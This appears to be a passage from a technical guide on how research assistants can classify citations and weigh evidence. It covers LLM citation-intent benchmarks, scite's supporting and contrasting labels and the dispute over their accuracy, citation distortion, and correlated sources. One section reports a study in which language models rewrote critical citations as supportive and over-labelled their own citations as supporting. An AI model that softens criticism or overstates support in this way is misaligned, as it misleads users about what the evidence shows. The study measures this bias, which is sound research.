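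The table gives macro-F1 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that was one of the two strongest in the group. The ACL-ARC figures are for prompts without examples, and the SciCite figures are for prompts with three examples.

| Information in the prompt | SciCite | ACL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sentence | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Citing sentence, abstracts and authors | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Abstracts | 0.42 | 0.20 |
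| Authors | 0.33 | 0.15 |

On both collections, all eight models did better with the sentence than without it. Bezerra and Amancio conclude that intent belongs to the act of citing, not to the cited work. A cited paper's abstract can show what the paper is about, but not whether an author cited it as a tool, a rival or a piece of history. If an assistant can't open a later paper, it should therefore record that paper's stance on the source as unknown rather than guess it from the abstract.

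Extra information beyond the citing sentence didn't help much either. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on SciCite by a small but statistically significant 0.025. The drop on ACL-ARC looks larger, but with 92 items it could be chance, and two of the eight models did slightly or clearly better with the extra information.

Definitions helped more. When the prompt explained each class and gave a sample sentence, gpt-oss-20b's score on SciCite rose from 0.66 to 0.76, and the score of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning rose from 0.63 to 0.66. Bezerra and Amancio tested this on only those two models and in one setting, but definitions add only a few lines to a prompt, so they are worth including anyway.

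### How far to trust the comparison with fine-tuned models

Bezerra and Amancio also fine-tuned two small classifiers, SciBERT and SPECTER, on each collection's training data. SPECTER's developers built it by training SciBERT further on which papers cite which. Both classifiers beat every prompt. SPECTER did better, scoring 0.85 on SciCite and 0.70 on ACL-ARC, compared with 0.76 and 0.62 for the best prompts.

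The SciCite gap is convincing because it comes from 1,466 citations. The ACL-ARC gap is much less certain. When Bezerra and Amancio trained SPECTER five times with different random starting points, its score varied from 0.64 to 0.76. They consider the advantage robust because even the worst run beat the best prompt. But all five runs used the same 92 citations, so they can't show how the results would differ with another 92. On these same citations, a gap of about 0.10 between two versions of the prompt was not statistically significant.

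Rare classes make this worse. According to *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), 51% of ACL-ARC's citations belong to the largest class, and three of the six classes each have under 5%. Bezerra and Amancio report that gpt-oss-20b labelled 5 of 16 "extension" citations correctly. But they pooled four rounds of the same test, so the 16 must come from four citations, which determine a sixth of the macro-F1 score.

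Fine-tuning also gives a classifier an advantage that may disappear in practice, because the classifier learns its annotators' habits as well as the meaning of the classes. An assistant for alignment research would have to apply it to preprints, company reports and forum posts that those annotators never saw. In Duan and Tan's test on other fields, described earlier, scores on SciCite's classes fell steeply. A developer who can label a few hundred citations from the user's own field should probably fine-tune a small model. Without such labels, a prompt with clear definitions may do as well as a classifier trained on other papers.

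Bezerra and Amancio found no benefit from reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The models that reasoned took between 22 and 653 times as long per citation as the fastest model. Labelling a million citations would take about five hours with the fastest models and 140 days with the slowest. An assistant checking 500 citations of one source would take seconds with the fastest models and about 100 minutes with the slowest.

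Their evidence on accuracy is weaker than their evidence on cost. Two of the Qwen models can run with or without reasoning, but the researchers ran them only without it, so they never compared the same model both ways. They also capped the length of the reasoning, and they attribute the reasoning models' lower scores mainly to that cap. In their results table, they list gpt-oss-20b, which produced the best prompted scores, as a model that reasons before answering. Reasoning might still help a stronger model with a higher cap, especially on passages where the author's view is not obvious.

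### Evidence about stronger models

All eight models fit on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card. Bezerra and Amancio left out closed models because companies can change them without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Their study therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning beats prompting in general. There seem to be no published SciCite or ACL-ARC scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

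*MUSES* (2026), a project on finding the papers that shape a researcher's next one, offers indirect evidence about a newer closed model, GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers used it to label about 105,000 citation passages, trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on those labels, and tested Qwen3-8B on 1,202 passages that people had labelled. Qwen3-8B found 93% of the "generative" citations, roughly those that shaped the later paper's own work, but only 63% of the citations it marked as generative were correct. The test set deliberately contained more generative citations than usual, so that 63% figure would probably be lower on ordinary papers. The results don't show whether the mistakes began with GPT-5.4-mini or Qwen3-8B, but they do suggest the same bias towards positive classes that Fogelson and colleagues saw in 2025.

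A stronger model might not score much higher on the old collections. In *MUSES*, two people labelled the same 300 passages and agreed on the detailed classes at a kappa of only 0.72, which limits how well any model can match them. A very high score would also be hard to interpret, because SciCite and ACL-ARC have been public for years and models may have been trained on their labels. A better test would use newly labelled citations from recent papers, including enough critical ones to measure whether the model finds them.

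### Criticism that the citing sentence does not contain

Suppose a paper cites an experiment in which a training method removed deceptive behaviour from a model. In the next sentence, the paper reports its own test of the method on a larger model, in which the behaviour returned. A classifier that sees only the first sentence will label the citation as background, and the assistant will miss a failed replication.

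Most test collections can't reveal this mistake because they contain one sentence and one label per citation. *MULTICITE* (Lauscher, Ko and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection without those limits, containing 12,653 labelled passages from 1,193 computational linguistics papers. Annotators marked every sentence they needed to assign a label, and in 17.1% of cases they needed more than one. In one example, an author says that Gliozzo and colleagues obtained "superior performance" with a simpler method, which looks like background. In the next sentence, the author says the goal is to improve that method further, so the earlier work motivates the new paper.

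Lauscher and colleagues then trained SciBERT on different amounts of text. The table shows how often it predicted at least one correct label, grouped by how many sentences the annotators had marked.

| Text used in training | One sentence marked | Two marked | Three marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Three sentences | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Exactly the sentences that annotators marked | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

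A longer window helped with longer passages but made short ones harder to classify, because it included unrelated sentences. Using the exact passage gave the best results, but a program first has to find it. Lauscher and colleagues trained a separate model to identify the right sentences, and it reached an F1 of at most 0.81.

The share of citations that need more than one sentence of context depends on what counts as necessary. *FINECITE* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2025) includes what the author takes from the cited work, how the author uses or judges it, and why the author mentions it. By this wider definition, the citing sentence matched the annotated passage in only 30% of 1,056 cases. A fixed window of four sentences matched in 19%, usually because it was too long. Annotators agreed fairly well on the passage as a whole (an F1 of 0.75) but poorly (0.42) on the part an assistant most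 needs, the words that express how the author uses or judges the work.

Allowing only one label per citation causes a different problem. Lauscher and colleagues found that 19.3% of citations had more than one function. One of their examples comes from a paper on retraining BERT, a well-known language model. The paper uses the published results as a baseline and reports that one version performs similarly and another is comparable or slightly better. A classifier that must choose one label could record the use and omit the comparison.

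Authors also cite the same work in several places within a paper. Papers in this collection mentioned the reference under study an average of 9.1 times, and those mentions served an average of 3.8 different functions. Lauscher and colleagues chose papers that discuss one reference at length, so the usual figures are lower. But papers that test or criticise a finding probably do discuss it at length. An assistant that classifies only the first mention, which is often in the introduction, will tend to label the citation as background.

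The models' actual errors fit this pattern. In Bezerra and Amancio's test, gpt-oss-20b labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background. At that rate, if a source had 500 citations and 18% were comparisons, as in ACL-ARC, the model would label about 48 of the 90 comparisons as background, and the assistant wouldn't read them. The eight models overall were also less accurate on citations that SciCite marks as central to the citing paper (64%) than on the rest (71%). Fogelson and colleagues found a bias towards use and extension, while Bezerra and Amancio found a bias towards background, so a developer can't assume which way a given model will err. Somebody should read a sample from every class, including background, before relying on the counts.

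Some criticism is so indirect that careful readers disagree about it. In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) gave GPT-5 a 1975 footnote that says Price introduced a distinction and Gilbert and Woolgar "then reiterated" it. Gilbert later suggested that the footnote could be a veiled rebuke for failing to credit Price. Without the full papers, GPT-5 labelled the citation "supplementary" in all 30 runs, and in 29 of them it predicted that Gilbert and Woolgar would cite Price. They do cite him, but not where they define the distinction.

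Simons then supplied the full texts and asked for alternative readings. In 73 of the 450 readings GPT-5 produced, the footnote played down Gilbert and Woolgar's discussion, and it challenged them in only 10. The examples in the prompt also influenced the results. GPT-5 suggested that the footnote was meant to help students only after Simons had mentioned references for students as a possibility. This is one unusually hard footnote, and Gilbert was hardly a neutral reader of it. Still, 30 identical answers show only that the model is consistent, so asking the same model the same question again gives an assistant little reason to be more confident in the answer.

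### Why a correct label does not show that the finding is true

Even a classifier that made none of these mistakes would identify only how later authors used a source. Correct labels would not have exposed the thin evidence in Porter and Jick's letter. They also would not show that an author had misunderstood a source, as many who cited the critiques of the Hawthorne effect apparently had.

Critics can be wrong too. A team that reports a failed replication may have used a different model or made an error in its code, and a label such as "contradicting" doesn't distinguish that team from one that found a real flaw. Other teams may never publish their failed replications, so even a complete set of correct labels would leave them out.

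An assistant should therefore use the classifier to decide what to read first. For each paper that appears to test the finding, it should open the full text and check whether the paper reports new data, whether it studied the same thing as the original, and what it found. The assistant could then record in the reception field, for example, that two later papers repeated the experiment and one got the same result, which is more informative to a user than a count of 40 supporting citations.

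## What scite's labels mean and how far to rely on them

Scite has already classified citations in much of the scientific literature as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. An assistant could read those labels instead of running its own classifier, but they have a narrower meaning than most readers would expect, and many citations have no label.

### From full text to label

Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) built scite using machine learning, conventional document processing and a network of researchers. The service gets the full text of papers through agreements with publishers and from PubMed, preprint servers and Unpaywall, which finds free copies. Its software locates each citation in the text, links it to the cited article, and stores the sentence with the ones before and after it. A deep learning model then assigns the citation a label. Users see the passage, its label and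 the section of the paper it appears in.

The model learned from examples that people had labelled. *Are Citation Counts Meaningful?*, a 2021 library guide from George Washington University, quotes scite's developers as saying that trained annotators with experience in various sciences had classified 43,665 statements. The developers tested the model on 9,708 labelled statements that they had kept out of its training.

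The annotators' rule was that a "supporting" or "contrasting" label "must be backed by scientific arguments" in the passage, such as an experimental result, an attempt to reproduce the finding, or a theoretical argument for or against it. Praise or blame alone doesn't count. *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) reprints five examples from the 2021 paper, summarised here.

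| Citing passage | Label | Scite's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In agreement with previous work", cells with an extra chromosome showed similar defects, though to a lesser extent | Supporting | The authors report a similar result of their own |
| "In contrast to several studies", the authors found no group differences in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion | Contrasting | The authors' own result differs |
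| The amygdala is a key structure for evaluating emotion | Mentioning | No evidence either way |
| The amygdala's role in social anxiety is "consistent with these findings" | Mentioning | Both findings come from earlier papers |
| A "now-discredited" article on vaccination and autism dissuaded parents from vaccinating | Mentioning | Criticism without contrary evidence |

Even the first two labels need care. "To a lesser extent" suggests that the new result might only partially support a claim about the size of the effect. The second example specifies that the earlier studies tested adults whose awareness of the faces was not restricted. This suggests that the new experiment differed in some way, so the results may be compatible. The passage also cites three studies in one bracket, and a reader would have to open all three to see how far each conflicts with the new result.

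### Criticism that counts as a mention

The "now-discredited" article is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which the journal later retracted. On March 8, 2021, scite's browser plug-in showed more than 1,000 statements citing the paper, according to a George Washington University guide. Scite had classed two as confirming, seven as disputing, and nearly all the others as mentions. The guide compares this with a 2019 study by Suelzer and others, who read 1,153 works that cite the paper and found that 838 (73%) were negative about it.

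The two counts use different units, since one paper can contain several statements, but the gap comes mainly from how scite defines its labels. Someone who writes in 2015 that Wakefield's paper is discredited usually presents no new data on vaccines and autism, so scite correctly applies its own rule and labels the sentence "mentioning". But a user would be badly misled by treating seven disputing statements out of a thousand as a measure of what scientists think of the paper. Scite's help desk has an article on why a retracted paper may have no disputing citations, so the question evidently comes up often.

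The rule also excludes praise from authors who tested nothing, like most of those who affirmed Porter and Jick's letter, so scite's count of supporting statements is less inflated than a count of approving ones would be. However, readers can learn little from scite's labels about a paper's reputation, even when that reputation is deserved.

### Which version the accuracy figures come from

The preprint by scite's developers describes 23 million full-text articles and 800 million classified statements, and calls the third label "disputing". In the published version, Nicholson and colleagues report more than 25 million articles and 880 million statements, and call the label "contrasting". The new word suits the amygdala example better, because those researchers reported a different result without necessarily disputing anyone's work.

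The accuracy figures below are from the preprint, and an assistant that quotes them should name it as the source. On the holdout set, the model's precision for contrasting statements was 85.19% and its F1 was 58.97%.

The accuracy figures are also old. Rife and colleagues reported that the database held over 6.4 million contrasting citations by 2024, but didn't measure accuracy again. They recommended that readers consult the 2021 paper until somebody publishes an independent test that uses scite's definitions or similar ones. If the company has replaced the model since then, the new one may be better, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing it.

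### How many contrasting statements the model misses

Precision of 85% sounds reassuring, but it describes only the statements that the model labelled as contrasting. To learn how many it overlooked, one needs recall (R), which follows from F1 and precision (P):

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.5897 × 0.8519 / (1.7038 − 0.5897) ≈ 0.45.

The model therefore found about 45% of the contrasting statements in the holdout set. If 0.8% of statements are contrasting, as scite's developers estimate, a model with the same precision and recall would label 10,000 statements as follows.

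| | Truly contrasting | Not contrasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled contrasting | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Given another label | 44 | 9,914 | 9,958 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The model misclassifies only 50 of the 10,000 statements when telling contrasting statements from the rest, so it is 99.5% accurate at that task. But a program that never labeled any statement as contrasting would be 99.2% accurate.

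A wrong contrasting label is also easier for a reader to catch than a missing one. If scite labels a statement as contrasting, it is probably right, and the reader can check in a minute by looking at the passage. A contrasting statement that scite misses looks like the thousands of ordinary mentions around it. If only one paper reports evidence against a source and scite has the passage, there is a 55% chance that it has no contrasting label. If three papers report such evidence and scite has all three passages, there is still about a 17% chance that none has a contrasting label, assuming the misses are independent.

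These estimates are rough, partly because the holdout set may have contained very few contrasting statements. The published percentages would exactly match a set with 51 contrasting statements if the model labelled 27 statements as contrasting, 23 of them correctly. Multiples of those numbers would also match. With only 51 cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths. If the real numbers were ten times larger, the recall estimate would be more reliable, but precision would be a worse guide to ordinary use because contrasting statements would be far more common in the set than in the literature. The model would then wrongly label about 43 statements in 10,000 as contrasting, rather than 6, and fewer than half of its contrasting labels would be right.

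The true share of contrasting statements may be higher than 0.8%. If 0.8% is the share that the model labels as contrasting, it leaves out the contrasting statements that the model missed. In 10,000 statements, the model would label 80 as contrasting, and about 68 of those labels would be correct. Those 68 would be 45% of all the contrasting statements, so the true total would be about 151. Contrary evidence would then make up about 1.5% of statements, which is nearly twice scite's figure but still rare.

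### An outside test with retracted papers

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, the librarians Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) tested scite on citations where one might expect strong criticism. They started from 1,396 retracted pharmacy publications and looked for systematic reviews and similar studies that cited them. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, assesses their quality and combines their results. The librarians found 324 such citations in 286 reviews, and scite had classified 98 of the citations.

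They then classified the 98 citations themselves, using the same three labels. They called a citation supporting if the review included the retracted study in its results without noting the retraction or seriously criticising the study's quality. They called it contrasting if the review described the study as retracted or discussed concerns about it, and mentioning if the review referred to it only in passing.

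| | Librarians: supporting | Librarians: mentioning | Librarians: contrasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scite: supporting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Scite: mentioning | 40 | 39 | 17 | 96 |
| Scite: contrasting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 39 | 17 | 98 |

Scite and the librarians agreed on 41 of the 98 citations, giving a kappa of 0.03, barely better than chance. Bakker and colleagues concluded that scite's accuracy was low in their sample and that relying on it alone would have hidden the main problem, that reviewers had used retracted studies as good evidence. The librarians did not work blind, because they recorded whether they agreed with scite's label before entering their own. Seeing scite's labels would tend to pull theirs towards agreement, so it can't explain the disagreement.

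### The founders' reply and the librarians' answer

Rife and colleagues replied that scite's labels record whether citing authors present evidence about a finding, whereas the librarians' labels recorded whether authors included a study and whether they knew it had been withdrawn. Whether authors noticed a retraction isn't evidence for or against the retracted study. Rife and colleagues added that most scientific disagreement has nothing to do with retractions, since the literature contains about 64,000 retractions and scite's database has millions of contrasting citations. All four are employees or contractors of Research Solutions, the company that owns scite, and hold shares in it. They disclose this and say they welcome outside tests.

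Rife et al. didn't have the librarians' 98 passages, so they illustrated their argument with three other citations, but these supported it poorly. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025) went through the three one by one in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al*.

- The first was a review that cited a 2014 paper by Li and others on magnesium and Alzheimer's disease. The librarians found no sign that anyone had retracted that paper. Li's team had withdrawn a 2013 paper after finding errors in it and had apparently published a corrected version in 2014, with the same words in the title in a slightly different order.
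- The second was a 2021 review by Zhang and others that cited a retracted article by Kaur. Rife and colleagues reversed the two, writing as if Kaur had cited Zhang. They also said that the librarians would have classed the citation as supporting. The librarians said they would have called it a mention, as scite did, because it only gave background in the introduction.
- The third came from a review whose subject was retractions by Brazilian researchers. The librarians declined to say how they would have labelled it, since their method was not designed for reviews of that kind.

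The first mistake is a warning for assistants, because a check that compares titles loosely could easily attach the 2013 retraction to the 2014 paper.

Bakker and colleagues argued that including a study in a systematic review is itself an evaluation, because reviewers decide whether the study is eligible, assess its risk of bias, and may test whether the overall result changes without it. They pointed out that scite's own developers describe the labels as a way to see how later research has evaluated a claim. They also clarified that they had not counted an included study as supporting if the reviewers had criticised it heavily, and apologised for describing their categories too briefly.

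Their answer contains its own slip, the claim that most citations in the study were classified as mentioning, "as they were by Scite". Scite did label most of them that way, but the librarians put only 39 of the 98 in that category.

### What each side established

The founders are right about the definitions. A review might include ten trials of a drug, five that found a benefit and five that found none. If the reviewers criticised none of them, the librarians' rule would class all ten citations as supporting, although the ten trials can't all be right about the drug. The other trials may support a given trial's result, but a reader has to compare the results to find out. So the 40 citations that the librarians called supporting and scite called mentions are not 40 errors by scite's standard, and the precision and recall in the 2023 paper don't measure how well the model applies scite's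 definitions.

The 17 contrasting citations are harder to judge. The librarians' category included both reviews that merely noted a retraction, which scite would count as mentions, and reviews that raised problems with a study's methods or results, which might qualify as scientific argument under scite's rule. The 2023 paper doesn't separate the two. Scite's recall can be used to check roughly how many met its definition. If all 17 did and the model finds 45% of such statements, the chance that it would find none is about one in 27,000. If only five did, the chance is about 5%. Either very few of the 17 were contrasting in scite's sense, or the model does much worse on systematic reviews than on its holdout set.

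But the founders showed only that one test was unsuitable, not that the labels are accurate. They referred readers to their own paper, whose preprint puts recall for contrasting statements below half under scite's own definitions. Neither side had two people relabel the same 98 passages by scite's rule, without seeing scite's labels, and compare the results. That would have been a better test and would have taken fairly little work.

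The librarians did show that a citation can be labeled "mentioning" even when the citing paper relies heavily on the source, which matters more to most users than the accuracy figures. A review that builds a retracted trial into its results can get the same label as one that names the trial once in its introduction, so users can't learn from scite's three labels whether a bad study has contaminated later work. A finer purpose label, such as SOFT's "use", would be more informative. Reading the whole review would be better still, since reviewers often list the studies they include in a table or a long string of references, and no single sentence shows how much weight each one carried.

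All this evidence comes from pharmacy and from retracted papers, which are unusual. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had drawn the sample for a different project. The result may not carry over to citations of ordinary papers, let alone to alignment research.

### Citations that scite has not read

The librarians considered missing content a bigger problem than wrong labels. Of the 324 citations they started with, 11 were to articles scite didn't have, which left 313.

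| What scite had | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cited article, but no record of the review citing it | 97 | 31% |
| A record of the citation, but no label because it lacked the full text | 118 | 38% |
| A label | 98 | 31% |

An assistant relying on scite would therefore have had no label for more than two-thirds of these citations. Scite has signed up more publishers over the years, and coverage may be better now than around 2022, when the librarians searched it. Coverage also varies by field, depending on which publishers a field uses and how many authors post free copies.

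scite can miss contrary evidence because its database lacks some citing papers and because its model fails to recognise some contrasting statements. Suppose that scite has a label for 31% of the papers that cite a source and that the model recognises 45% of the contrasting statements among them. A paper that reports contrary evidence then has only about a 14% chance of appearing with a contrasting label. If three papers report such evidence, there is about a 64% chance that scite shows none of them as contrasting. This is only a rough guide to how large the problem can be, because the calculation assumes that disputing papers are as likely as any others to be in the database and that each makes its case in one passage.

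Scite includes preprints, which helps with alignment research. But it draws on publishers and archives, so it probably has few of the company reports and forum posts where alignment researchers often publish their objections. A failed replication reported only in a forum post wouldn't appear there, so the assistant would have to look for it with an ordinary search.

### Rules for an assistant that uses the labels

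When an assistant reports a scite label, it should also show the citing sentence and any neighbouring sentences needed to understand it. A user who sees "now-discredited" in a sentence labelled "mentioning" will understand what the label leaves out. The user can also notice when a contrasting result came from a different kind of patient or model. The assistant should say that the label is scite's, because the user may otherwise take "supporting" for the assistant's own opinion.

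The assistant should never treat the absence of contrasting labels as agreement. It should report how many citing papers it knows of and how many have a label. For example, it could write: "Scite has labelled citations from 25 of the 80 papers known to cite this experiment. None is labelled contrasting. I have not checked the other 55." It would have no grounds for writing "no later paper disputes the result".

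The assistant should check for retractions separately, because scite deliberately keeps them out of these labels. If a user asks whether later work depends on a source, the labels aren't enough, and the assistant should open the reviews and the most closely related papers, whatever their labels. If the assistant uses the labels to set its reading order, it should read the few contrasting passages first, then the supporting ones, and then a sample of the mentions, where most of the missed disagreements will be.

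Finally, an assistant should not turn the counts into a score for how likely a paper is to be true. The scite index divides the number of supporting statements by the total of supporting and contrasting ones, and scite's dashboards calculate it for groups of papers over two years, five years or their lifetime. It measures impact, but is easy to misread as a probability because it falls between 0 and 1. A paper with scite's average rates of 6.5% supporting and 0.8% contrasting statements would score 0.89. The index also excludes mentions, which make up 92.6% of statements, so for a paper with 100 citing statements it would usually depend on about seven.

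The index also doesn't weight studies by quality. Twenty small studies that share a flaw would count 20 times as much as one careful failed replication. An assistant that has read the replication should describe it and say how much it changes the assistant's own view of the claim.

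## Separating the assistant's judgement from the source's

An assistant that states its own view of a claim must be able to disagree with the sources it cites. Language models tend not to disagree much, at least when they write citing sentences. Liu and colleagues had six models write such sentences and found the models less critical than human authors.

### Less criticism in machine-written citations

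Liu and colleagues took 1,746 NLP papers from 2025 and hid the sentences that contained citations, 63,944 in all. For each gap, they gave a model one sentence on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the author cited there. They asked it to name that many real papers, write a replacement sentence, and label its own citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the human sentences and the replacements.

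In one gap, the human authors had written that language models "fail to achieve functional ToM" (theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking). GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that recent work "has shown" that models can exhibit such capabilities.

The six models wrote contrasting citations 11% to 17% of the time, compared with 19% for the human authors. Each model turned between 12.5% and 31.1% of the critical human sentences into supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supporting sentences into critical ones. The table shows the three models that most often replaced criticism with support.

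| Writer | Contrasting | Supporting | Critical sentences that became supporting | Supporting, by the model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | 21% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 38% | 31% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 41% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 39% | 28% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models turn criticism into endorsement far more often than the opposite. This is true of the counts, but it adds little beyond the models' overall shift towards supporting sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences 41% of the time overall, so if it had ignored the neighbouring sentences, it would have replaced 41% of the critical sentences with supporting ones. It actually replaced 29%, so it must have picked up some of the criticism from the context. The same holds for the other two models in the table.

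The models also hadn't read the human author's argument, and they chose their own papers to cite. In the theory-of-mind example, GPT-5.1 cited *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, not the paper the human author had criticised. Its sentence agrees with that title, except that it changes "may have" to "has shown". So the experiment measures what models predict an author will write. It doesn't show that a model will report a critical paper as favourable after reading it.

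Guessing alone can't explain the results, though. A model that chose the most common kind of citation when unsure would write more mentions and fewer supporting and contrasting sentences. Instead, three of the six models wrote nearly twice as many supporting sentences as the human authors.

Liu and colleagues tested whether more context would help, using GPT-5.1 on 600 gaps chosen so that a third of the human sentences were contrasting. Given one sentence on either side of the gap, GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting sentences 10.0% of the time. The share was 10.4% with the whole paragraph and 10.9% with the paper's abstract as well. With live web search, tested on almost the same set of gaps, the share was 10.2%. This is good evidence that the narrow window didn't cause the shift. But GPT-5.1 was never given the whole paper, so it still lacked most of the results and reasoning that might have led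 the author to criticise a source.

The judge model might have read machine-written sentences as more favourable than they were, so three people labelled a small sample without seeing the model's labels. For 77 gaps that GPT-5.1 had filled, a majority of the three labelled 26% of the human sentences and 18% of the replacements as contrasting. They labelled 37% of the human sentences and 55% of the replacements as supporting. The replacements therefore included about six fewer contrasting sentences and 14 more supporting ones, so the sample is better evidence that GPT-5.1 added approval than that it left out criticism.

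Several of the models were old by the time the study appeared. Of the two newest, DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to the human rate of criticism, at 17%, and GPT-5.1 wrote the largest share of supporting sentences. Nobody has run the test on the strongest models of late 2026, and it is unclear from these six whether those models would tend more toward criticism or support.

The comparison between the models' own labels and the judge's is the most useful result for someone designing an assistant. GPT-5.1 labelled 67% of its citations as supporting, but the judge gave that label to only 41%. The gap isn't all error, because GPT-5.1 had information about which papers it meant to cite, while the judge had only the sentences. Still, the model that wrote a sentence shouldn't also decide whether the source supports it. A separate check against the source should assign the label.

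When human authors cited papers to contrast with their own work, they tended to choose recent, less-cited ones. The papers that models cited for the same purpose were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. An assistant that relies on its memory for opposing views may therefore find only old and famous ones, so it should search separately for recent papers with few citations.

### How citations alone built up a claim

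Most judgements rest on several sources, which may be less independent than they look. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through the literature. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-weakening disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the protein or its precursors in this disease, with 675 citations among them.

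Only a few of the papers tested patients' muscle for these molecules. Four that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to such data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six papers with data that weakened or refuted the claim received the other 6%. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers and reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

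Reviews then spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, or chains of citations from one paper to the next, and found 220,553 that supported the claim and 28 that were critical. One review with no data of its own lay on 63% of all the paths. The path count overstates the support because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites four studies, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths to the same four studies.

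Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One early paper said that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later papers cited it for the statement that the deposits precede other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this point about timing led to papers that didn't discuss timing. Another study found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this as confirmation.

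Greenberg did almost all the reading and classifying alone, and a second investigator checked 17% of the papers. The study covers a single claim and ends in 2007, and Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true. Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviewed 51 studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, and found that an article questioning the operation had been cited only twice in its network. The bias is often milder than in Greenberg's network, where the average supportive data paper received more than 20 times as many citations as the average critical one. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that studies that concluded the chemical was harmful were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones.

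An assistant can avoid joining such a chain by tracing each repeated claim back until it reaches data, or a paper that contains nothing on the subject. *Micropublications* describes a data format that links each claim to the statements, data and methods that support it. The assistant should then group the sources by where their data came from. This takes some care because two papers can report the same study. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a review of research on pools and childhood asthma, the most-cited paper reported a study that another paper had reported the year before.

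After that, the assistant can compare design and scope. In Greenberg's case, the supportive papers, unlike those from the independent laboratories, didn't report how many fibres were affected. Their chemical tests also couldn't reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor. An assistant reading all ten papers in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that nobody had established the build-up as a regular feature of the disease, even though almost every author who mentioned it said otherwise. To answer the question today, it would also need the studies published since.

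### What several dependent sources are worth

"Count each source once" is a good rule for copies but too strict for sources that share only some of their errors. Two studies from one laboratory may use the same chemical test on different patients. If the test is faulty, both studies are wrong, but the second still gives some protection against the possibility that the first study's patients were unusual.

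There is a formula for a simple version of this problem. If *k* sources are equally precise, with normally distributed errors, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Four unrelated studies (ρ = 0) are worth four, and four copies (ρ = 1) are worth one. With a correlation of 0.5, four studies are worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Adding more of them helps very little, since even 200 such studies would be worth slightly less than two.

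Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports. Each report in their test was right 65% of the time. The table shows the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, and how probable they make the answer if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The probabilities follow from the researchers' weights.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the reports are right |
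|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

The researchers then gave four language models six reports from two sources and told them how accurate and how strongly related the reports were. They asked for a probability, first without further instructions and then with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse by almost exactly the amount the rule itself would cause. Their original answers must therefore have been nearly correct. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction closely in only 165 cases, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

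A developer should therefore test this instruction on the assistant's own model before adding it to the prompt. The experiment was also much easier than real research, where nobody tells the assistant how strongly two studies are related. The assistant can instead judge the evidence twice, once treating related studies as independent and once treating each group of related studies as a single study. If both judgements lead to the same conclusion, the exact correlation doesn't matter. Otherwise, the assistant should say that its conclusion depends on how independent the studies are.

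The same caution applies to an assistant built from several agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a search index or an intermediate summary may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to. If three reader agents all accept a claim after reading the same review, they have still found only one source for it.

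### What a reporting verb commits the writer to

When an assistant describes a source, the verb it chooses shows the reader whether it agrees. These verbs differ in meaning, though many writers vary them for style.

- "Reports" commits the assistant only to saying that the statement or result is in the source.
- "Argues" adds that the authors hold the view and give reasons for it, and leaves open whether the reasons are good.
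- "Finds" says that the authors got the result from some kind of study. Many readers will also assume that the assistant accepts the result, so the sentence should include the sample or method.
- "Shows" says that the result is true.

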